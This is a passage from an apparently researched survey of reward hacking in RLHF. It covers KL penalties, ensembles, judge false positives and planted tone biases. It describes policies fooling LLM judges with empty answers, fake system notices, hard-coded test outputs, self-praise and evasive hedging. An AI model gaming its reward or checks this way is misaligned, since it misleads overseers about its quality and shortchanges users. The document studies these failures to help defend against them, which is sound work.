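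Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its relatives train the policy directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. All three showed the same hump, with quality rising and then falling. When the researchers allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, it was often at its best after a quarter of the training data and got worse from there. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, like their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the hump seems better established than its exact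 equation. Using a tone judge to pick the better answer in each pair for DPO would probably carry the same risk.

### How the safe distance depends on data

More preference data makes a better reward model, which should move the peak outwards. Gao and colleagues saw this but found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve:

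gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm, there is no more information for further optimisation to use, and it mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

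Because the KL divergence that the data can support grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, it takes much more data to allow further optimisation. With p = 0.01 (an invented value), 100,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6, and 10 million support about 12.2. This hundredfold increase in data raises the ceiling on the gain from 3.9σ to 4.9σ.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are strong evidence that the benefit of data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence that it follows the √(log M) curve.

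Developers can't use the rule's numbers to decide how much KL divergence to allow in training, because the tests only reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy, and reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently. The rule also assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. If the people or models who supply them consistently favour flattery, the reward model only learns that preference more precisely as M grows. A general-purpose language model that applies a rubric to tone may have no M to count.

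### What a KL penalty can do

Gao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, a KL penalty like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, at several strengths. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The policy moved along the same curve but stopped sooner, much as it would if training had ended early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

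Later work suggests that a penalty does more than mimic early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models on general instructions and stopped every run early, at its best training win rate, so a penalty that only mimicked early stopping should have added little. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 52.8% of the time with a penalty and 44.2% without one, and a model half that size showed a similar gap.

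In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They found that a penalty strong enough to stop overoptimisation on its own also prevented much of the genuine improvement.

### Measurements closer to tone

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports a direct test in which a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The researchers varied how far the policy could move from its starting point. A looser limit gave higher sentiment scores and less fluent text. With no limit, the policy produced stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the context. This matches the general pattern, in which the proxy score rises while the text gets worse. The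 researchers had no separate measure of how good the positive writing was, so the experiment can't show where the true reward peaked.

Some sentiment experiments can't reveal overoptimisation because they define the classifier's score as the true reward, which leaves no separate measure for it to diverge from. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), which also plots sentiment scores against KL divergence, is one example.

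In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained summarisers on a general preference reward and found that a stronger KL penalty went with flatter summaries. The variance of the sentiment scores was 0.210 before reinforcement learning, and fell to 0.184 with a weak penalty, 0.121 with a medium one and 0.073 with a strong one. A stronger penalty should instead keep the variance closer to 0.210, because it pulls the model towards its starting point. The paper doesn't resolve this contradiction, so it is weak evidence about how KL penalties affect tone.

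The clearest result for a style reward comes from *Better Call Reward*, in which Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for three surface features of legal writing: citations, legal jargon and length. A hand-written formula computed the reward, with no judge involved, and training included a mild KL penalty. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

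The proxy reward climbed steadily during training, from about −0.5 to +1.7. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%, because the model nearly stopped giving answers. The share of responses containing a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 11%.

The length limit may be part of the cause. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the software cut every response off at 256 tokens, and the prompt required the answer to come last. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or was just cut off before it could give one.

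A developer watching only the average true reward would have seen the collapse as a small drop. The measure gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Based on the published rates, the average fell from about 0.10 before training, when the model was guessing, to about 0.035 afterwards, when it mostly gave no answer. The same could happen with tone if the quality check scores an empty answer as neutral.

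### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty works best against errors that are small and common. Suppose one answer in a million contains an odd string of characters that the judge overrates by 1,000 points. If training makes that string appear in one answer in a hundred, the average proxy reward rises by 10. The other 99 answers in a hundred are the same as before, so the KL divergence is only about 0.08 and the true reward hardly changes.

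Suppose instead that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a KL divergence of 0.08, no policy can raise its average score by more than √(2 × 0.08) = 0.4. To gain more, it would have to change many of its answers, which would increase the penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this contrast into a theorem. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They call an error X heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, so that

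e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

If a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better than that model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and there is no upper limit on how good an answer can be, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the true reward.

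The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. Scores for 16,000 ordinary generated texts roughly followed a bell curve. They then ran an automated search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have raised the reward by only about 0.02, too little to justify the resulting KL divergence of about 13.

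This danger is probably small for many tone judges, because a score with an upper limit can't have heavy-tailed errors. A rubric judge that grades balance from 1 to 5, for example, can never overrate an answer by more than 4 points. A classifier that returns log odds, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, has no such limit. But a bounded score prevents only the catastrophic case. Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if a judge's errors are unrelated to true quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. A tone judge that overrates flattery makes small, frequent errors, which a policy can exploit on every prompt.

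### Avoiding steep peaks in the reward

Instead of limiting how far the policy moves, Ackermann and colleagues tried to control where it ends up. Their method, gradient regularisation, relies on the gradient, which describes how the average reward would change if each of the policy's parameters changed slightly. A large gradient means the policy is on steep ground, where tiny changes make a big difference to the score. The method subtracts a penalty for steepness:

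objective = average proxy reward − γ · (size of gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that the true quality of an answer shouldn't jump when the answer barely changes. If the score does jump, the score is probably wrong, so a policy that stays on flat ground is more likely to be somewhere the judge is accurate. The formal proof assumes smoothly varying actions, while a language model picks separate tokens, so for language models the case rests mainly on experiments.

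One of these used a language-model judge. The policy solved school maths problems, and a small Qwen model scored each solution for correctness from 1 to 5. Although the judge was given the right answer, the policy learned to fool it with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

| Training against the judge | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
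| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

*Share of test problems solved correctly.*

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this, and gradient regularisation worked better still. Gradient regularisation also beat a KL penalty on general instructions, with a win rate of 59.2% against 52.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model. It more than doubled the time each update took, but total training time rose only slightly because writing the answers takes far longer than updating the policy. The gradient also grew as the hacking set in, which might make it useful as a warning sign.

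The researchers got some of the benefit more simply by periodically replacing the starting model in the KL penalty with the current policy. On summaries, this raised one small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but it did not help the strongest model they tested.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method, gradient regularisation, could favour a reward peak that is flat but wrong, though they know of no reward with that shape. A tone judge may produce one. Tricks with brackets and tags work only in the right form, but a preference for compliments or noncommittal endings is broader, because thousands of wordings would earn the same small bonus. If so, the policy could exploit the judge without reaching a region where the reward changes sharply. None of these experiments tested gradient regularisation on a tone reward, so both its benefit there and this weakness remain inferences.

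### Several reward models instead of one

If one reward model makes a mistake, others may not. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. An invented example shows how these methods differ. None of its three answers deserves a score above 3.

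| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean can't tell the first answer from the second. The other two methods can, but every method ranks the third answer highest.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models, or penalising disagreement between them, prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n selection from as many as 12,500 answers, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. With those noisy labels, combining the models improved final performance by up to about 75% over a single model. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods only reduced overoptimisation. Adding a small KL penalty prevented it without visibly reducing performance, with a coefficient of 0.01 compared with the 0.2 that a single reward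 model needed.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was less encouraging. It used human preference data to compare two kinds of ensemble. In one, the members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their final training. In the other, each member was pretrained separately, which is much more expensive. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. This diversity improved results when larger reward models selected the best of many summaries. The selected summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with the ensemble that shared a pretrained model and 90% with the separately pretrained one.

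But some exploits worked against every ensemble. When the researchers trained a policy to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of each ensemble had all learned the same associations and extended them too far, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

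The two studies used different data, which may explain much of the gap between their results. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model with random mistakes added, and separate reward models could average those mistakes out. Human preferences also contain consistent tastes, such as the liking for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, and every model trained on human preferences will learn these tastes.

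General-purpose language models used as judges can share blind spots too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used as its reward the probability that a judge would say yes when asked whether a maths solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four judges from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

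Giving the judge the right answer on 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the damage. Tone has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent would be a small set of prompts with answers that people had already agreed were balanced or warm to a given degree. It is unknown whether so few would be enough for tone.

This suggests that an ensemble of tone judges would help against biases specific to one judge but do little about biases they share. A preference for flattery seems to be one of the shared biases, since all three general-purpose judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests favoured it.

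### Selecting less greedily

Best-of-n always returns the answer with the highest score, which is also the answer whose score is most likely to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse: the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. A tempered version of best-of-n, known as soft best-of-n, draws the answer at random, with better odds for higher scores:

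probability of choosing answer i = e^(λ · score of i) / Σ e^(λ · score of j)

The sum runs over all n answers. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The table applies this to the four invented answers about rent control from the first section, where D got an extra point because of its style.

| Answer | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | Ordinary best-of-n |
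|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 25% | 7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| B | 3 | 25% | 20% | 4.5% | 0% |
| C | 3 | 25% | 20% | 4.5% | 0% |
| D | 4 | 25% | 53% | 91% | 100% |

With λ = 1, the judge's mistaken preference for D decides the outcome about half the time instead of every time.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this approach "hedging", in the sense of hedging a bet, not cautious wording. They tested it on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a proxy that was accurate except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when the faulty region was only the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. A judge can therefore be right about 95% of answers and still mislead best-of-n, because when n is large the highest-scoring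 answer usually falls in the other 5%.

The difficulty is choosing λ. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes greedier, so the best setting is easy to find for anyone who can measure the true reward on a sample of answers. For tone, that would mean collecting human ratings. The method also acts only when the model answers a user and leaves the policy unchanged, so it can't undo habits the policy learned in training. In some of the researchers' tests, the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, so the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the judge.

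## Which of a judge's flaws a model learns to exploit

A judge may overrate flattery, lists, jargon and notes about careful revision, yet a policy trained against it may learn to exploit only one of these flaws. To predict which one, researchers have started to measure both what the policy writes before training and what the judge accepts. Most of this work uses judges of correctness, because an empty answer to a maths problem is plainly wrong. One set of experiments includes a judge with a planted preference about tone.

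### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in their judge by accident, when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and rewarded matches. During training the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was writing only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and the judge was marking them correct.

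The researchers then showed ten empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. For each empty answer, they measured the false-positive rate, the share of times a judge accepted it as good. The rate for the answer "Thought process:" was 67% to 91% with Qwen2.5-72B and 2% to 29% with GPT-4o, depending on the question set. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 58% of the problems in one maths set.

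Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 or 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty answers than those with 32 or 72 billion, so bigger judges were not reliably safer. Training helped much more than size. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on data that included 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers, and its average false-positive rate fell to 0.1%.

### Exposure

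A flaw in the judge does no harm if the policy never writes anything that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this observation into a prediction. Under GRPO, training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so they multiplied the two rates:

exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of answers the policy generates in each training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Their product is the expected number of rewards the pattern receives per step at the start of training.

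Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, as it did in this study, and the judge has two flaws:

| Flaw | Answers showing it | Judge accepts | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, less reliable | 2% (5.1 per step) | 60% | 3.1 |
| Rare, more reliable | 0.5% (1.3 per step) | 90% | 1.2 |

Judged by exposure, the common flaw is the greater concern, although someone who audited only the judge would worry more about the rare one. In the study's main experiments, the policy never exploited a pattern with exposure below 1.92. The rare flaw is below that level and the common one is above it.

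### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of empty answer, including a lone "{", the word "True", "Thought process:", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice telling the judge to say yes. The policy, a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely wrote such answers unprompted, and only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the patterns. Even with a judge that accepted all of them, exposure would have been below 0.03.

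The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with empty ones. They made three starting policies, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern from how readily the judges accepted it.

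They then measured both rates and recorded the exposure of every pattern before training began. The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Three of the runs were controls with no planted patterns. For each pattern, they tracked the share of test answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

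The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, none of them controls. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the starting policy wrote that pattern. The pattern exploited first had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the one the starting policy wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

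A judge's general accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge classified the policy's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, and the model it was built from, also used as a judge, did so with 93.3% accuracy. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

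The agreement across all twelve runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs began from only three starting policies. The planted answers also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a very high share. Six further runs partly address both problems. Each had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure was either the less readily accepted or the less common of the two. In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

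One of those runs closely resembles the invented example above. The policy claimed special authority for its answer 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems. About 0.6% of the time, the policy wrote an empty explanation of why its answer was correct, and the judge accepted that on 90% of problems. The policy began to exploit the claim of authority at step 60.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

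The main runs used a set of hard problems, each of which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a set of easy problems, each of which it had solved five to seven times. All the exploitation happened on the hard problems. On the easy ones, the model did not learn to exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

The cause appears to lie in how GRPO grades answers against each other. Lyu and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer has this advantage:

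advantage = √[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

When an empty answer is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, q is 1/8 and the empty answer's advantage is about 2.5. On an easy problem, where the judge also accepts five correct answers, q is 6/8 and the advantage drops to about 0.5. The exploit earns the same reward in both groups, but its advantage is smaller on the easy problem because correct answers earn that reward too.

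A rejected exploit also counts against the pattern. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the advantage of a pattern is roughly

(FPR − q) / √[q(1 − q)]

so training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. In the early steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of all answers to easy ones. With values from the middle of those ranges, the two invented flaws come out as follows:

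| Flaw | Average advantage, hard prompts (q = 21%) | Average advantage, easy prompts (q = 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts 60% | +0.96 | −0.08 |
| Judge accepts 90% | +1.69 | +0.54 |

On easy prompts, training would slightly discourage the first flaw. The researchers saw the difference that the arithmetic predicts, though difficulty may not fully explain it, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources.

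For a tone judge, a "hard" prompt would be one on which few answers score well. Suppose a judge rarely gives answers about abortion high marks for balance, but readily does so when they end noncommittally. An answer with that ending would then outscore most other answers to the same question. On a cooking question, where nearly every answer scores as balanced, the ending would give little advantage. This is an inference, since no tone judge was involved.

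### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does little to predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In three of the four later runs where the rival pattern had the higher false-positive rate, the rival overtook the first exploit by step 300. This happens because once the policy gives mostly answers that the judge accepts 60% of the time, q is close to 60% and those answers no longer have an average advantage. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time still has one, provided the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the rival pattern, and the first exploit remained more common.

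The rival patterns that took over started with exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, so 1.92 isn't a safe limit. The limit probably also depends on run length. In the main runs, exploited patterns typically collected several hundred rewards before they counted as exploited, and doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time this took. A pattern that earns one reward per step may need more than 300 steps to reach that point.

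Patching one flaw did little to delay exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

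Better judges have fewer exploitable flaws, but a remaining flaw may still work on most problems. The researchers audited two newer Qwen judges. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost never accepted any other pattern. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected nearly every pattern, but it accepted "{" on 85% of problems.

How soon exploitation becomes common depends on more than its starting rate. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes, such as letting the policy write its own tests. They defined hacking as beginning at the first step where at least half the answers cheated. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach that point than policies that had rarely cheated.

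The training set-up accounted for part of this. Cheating started earlier when more answers were sampled per problem, probably because a rare cheat had more chances to appear and earn a reward. It also started earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with a cheat the policy has already discovered. They fitted a simulator to a few small runs and used it to choose four better orderings of the same problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of cheating by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings.

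In one of their loopholes, the policy could pass by satisfying only the example tests. At first, most answers that passed this way were real but faulty attempts at the task, and few had the expected outputs written directly into the code. The hard-coded answers nevertheless came to dominate. This resembles the takeovers in the maths experiments if, as seems likely, hard-coded answers pass the example tests more reliably than faulty programs do.

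Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as badly written rewards, though developers usually focus on the rewards. If this applies to tone rewards, changing the choice and order of prompts could delay an exploit even if the judge stayed the same.

### A planted preference for blessings

None of the experiments so far in this section rewarded tone. Wang and colleagues did so in a training environment called CHERRL, which puts their equation for a judge's score (true reward plus bias plus noise) into practice. A clean judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks for one planted feature, and its verdict, b, is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy trains on the sum:

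proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

The software records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see which one the policy is raising. The clean score stands in for the true reward, though it also comes from a language model.

They planted four biases, one at a time:

- lexical, a liking for particular words, such as "empower"
- format, a liking for a fixed structure
- tone, a liking for blessing phrases, which in practice meant polite or reassuring closings
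- self-praise, a liking for statements that the answer is good

They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with each bias on health questions and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, judged from both the gap between the two rewards and the spread of the planted feature. The last column shows scores on a separate benchmark for each type of task.

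| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Lexical | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Instructions | Lexical | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
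| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |

The policy learned to exploit the tone bias on health questions sooner than any other bias. Before training, it scored 42.8 on the health benchmark. Clean training added 4.6 points, while training with the tone bias, a preference for blessings, added only 0.4. This difference did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, where the policy trained with the tone bias scored 10.7 and the cleanly trained one scored 10.6.

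On the instruction-following tasks, the policy never exploited the same tone bias. Wang and colleagues think polite closings are too rare in such answers for the policy to have received the bonus often enough to learn from it. They give the same explanation for the format bias on health questions, which the policy also failed to exploit. They didn't test this explanation, but it agrees with the exposure study, since a judge that always rewards blessings has no effect on a policy that never writes one.

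Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks and did the most damage, lowering both benchmark scores well below where they were before training. The first flaw a policy exploits may therefore not be the most damaging, and a short trial run could miss a worse one.

### Features that accompany good answers

The odds ratio in the table is the researchers' explanation for why some biases took so much longer to exploit than others. It compares how common the planted feature is among successful answers and among unsuccessful ones:

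odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers)

Suppose that 10 successful answers contain self-praise and 100 don't, which gives odds of 0.1. Among unsuccessful answers, 20 contain it and 100 don't, which gives odds of 0.2. The odds ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5, so self-praise goes with worse answers. A ratio of 1 means no connection, and a ratio above 1 means the feature goes with better answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5.

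Within each task, exploitation began later for features with lower odds ratios. The proposed mechanism is that ordinary training for quality also reinforces whatever tends to appear in good answers. A feature with a high ratio therefore becomes more common, and receives the bonus more often, before the bonus has much effect. The clean score discourages a feature with a low ratio, so the bonus has to outweigh that effect for the feature to spread.

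The mechanism is plausible, but six runs are weak evidence for it, and the ratios depend on the period over which they are measured. When that period is the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the ratio for the format bias on instructions rises from 0.86 to 1.01, while the ratio for the lexical bias on health falls from 0.91 to 0.78. This reverses their order, even though the policy exploited the lexical bias 210 steps sooner. The best-supported part of the pattern is that, on both tasks, self-praise had clearly the lowest ratio and the policy started exploiting it last.

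The size of the bonus also affected how soon exploitation began. On health questions, models began exploiting the lexical bias at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. Natural biases may be much smaller than any of these bonuses, since the clean score only runs from 0 to 1.

### How easily the model can produce the pattern

Most of the planted features spread fast after exploitation began. The lexical feature on health questions went from 20% of answers to 60% in 18 steps. The format feature, however, took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

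Wang and colleagues suspected that the format was difficult for the model. They asked the untrained policy directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone feature in 98.7% of attempts, self-praise in 95% and the required format in only 66%.

The difficulty of producing an exploit seems to limit how fast it spreads after the policy has found it, whereas the odds ratio concerns how soon the policy finds it. Self-praise and changes in tone were both easy to produce, but self-praise was slow to appear, while changes in tone appeared quickly on health questions. Any chat model can add a kind word or a caveat on request, so difficulty is unlikely to protect a tone judge.

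### Why a mild bias may be enough for tone

Chat models already write in ways that a tone judge might overrate. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 online posts with the highest-scoring reply from each post's community. The models hedged no matter how clear the situation was, including when a partner tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top reply to that post called it abuse. The models' average sentiment score was 0.84, compared with 0.13 for the community's replies.

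In the maths experiments, the policy almost never wrote empty answers until the researchers planted them, so even a judge that accepted every empty answer would hardly ever have rewarded one. Hedging and softening are common from the start, so even a judge with a mild bias towards them could reinforce them often. No experiment has tested this inference about hedging and softening. Lyu and colleagues used maths problems with whole-number answers, one small policy and patterns they had planted themselves, and their judges gave only a yes or a no.

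An invented example shows how the sums might work. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers end noncommittally, and the judge, which scores balance from 1 to 5, gives those answers 0.1 points more than they deserve. They are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. On average they score 0.07 points above the mean for all answers. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average advantage is 0.14. Multiplied by how often the pattern appears, this gives a rough measure of how hard training pushes towards it:

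| Pattern | Share of answers | Average advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncommittal ending, overrated by 0.1 points | 30% | 0.14 | 0.042 |
| Empty maths answer that the judge accepts 60% of the time | 2% | 0.96 | 0.019 |

The push towards the noncommittal ending is about twice as strong, although anyone auditing the two judges would call the second flaw far worse. An auditor could easily miss a bias of a tenth of a point.

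The comparison leaves out how hedging affects the clean part of the score, which could make tone exploits either more or less likely. Caveats often belong in good answers, especially when the evidence is mixed. If hedged answers also earn higher scores for sound reasons, legitimate training would make hedging even more common, as the odds ratio suggests. If the rubric rewards clear conclusions, as the one used by Phan and colleagues does, the clean part of the score would discourage hedging.

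The starting rate of hedging also varies widely with the prompt. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers, and the people used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the models. In 35 of 49 comparisons in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models hedged significantly more when the user expressed feelings, particularly sadness, loneliness and distress. They also hedged more when they disagreed with the user. A model trained on messages from unhappy users would probably start with much more hedging for a biased judge to reinforce than one trained on quiz questions.

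## Rewards for balanced tone and the drift to uniform neutrality

Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 the same critical question about Christianity and about Islam. For Christianity, the model listed ten kinds of harm, from covered-up abuse to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and suggested narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements.

A model can make two such answers match by criticising both religions equally hard or by evading both questions. A judge that checks only for equal treatment rewards both strategies equally. Since chat models already hedge a lot, training with such a judge could easily reinforce evasion until the model is neutral about everything.

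### Political Consistency Training

In May 2026, Phan's team published Political Consistency Training, a method meant to make a model treat both sides alike without making it evasive. Most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco.

Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel. Five prompt templates and four words (good, bad, right and wrong) give 20 prompts per subject. The model has to argue, for example, that labor unions are bad and that the Chamber of Commerce is bad. This produces 1,000 pairs of answers, which judges score on two measures:

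- Sentiment consistency: a judge reads both answers in a pair and scores the difference in treatment as 0 (none), 1 (slight) or 2 (frequent or obvious). The judge looks for covert framing techniques as well as positive or negative feeling.
- Helpfulness consistency: a judge scores each answer separately, from 0 to 2, for doing what the user asked. Despite the name, this is an average level of helpfulness, not a comparison between the two sides.

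Both become percentages, and higher is better.

The training prompts are different. The researchers filtered Wikipedia's list of controversial issues down to about 500 political topics, then made 500 prompts for each of two rewards. Prompts such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi" go to the sentiment judge described earlier, which places each answer between a left-wing and a right-wing anchor. Requests to explain how good or bad something is go to a separate helpfulness judge, which grades from 0 to 5. The software converts that grade into a reward:

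| Answer to a one-sided request | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gibberish or off-topic | −4 |
| Refusal, or "both sides" with no substance | −2 |
| Some attempt, mostly hedging | −1 |
| On topic, but generic or heavily caveated | −0.5 |
| Specific evidence | +1 |
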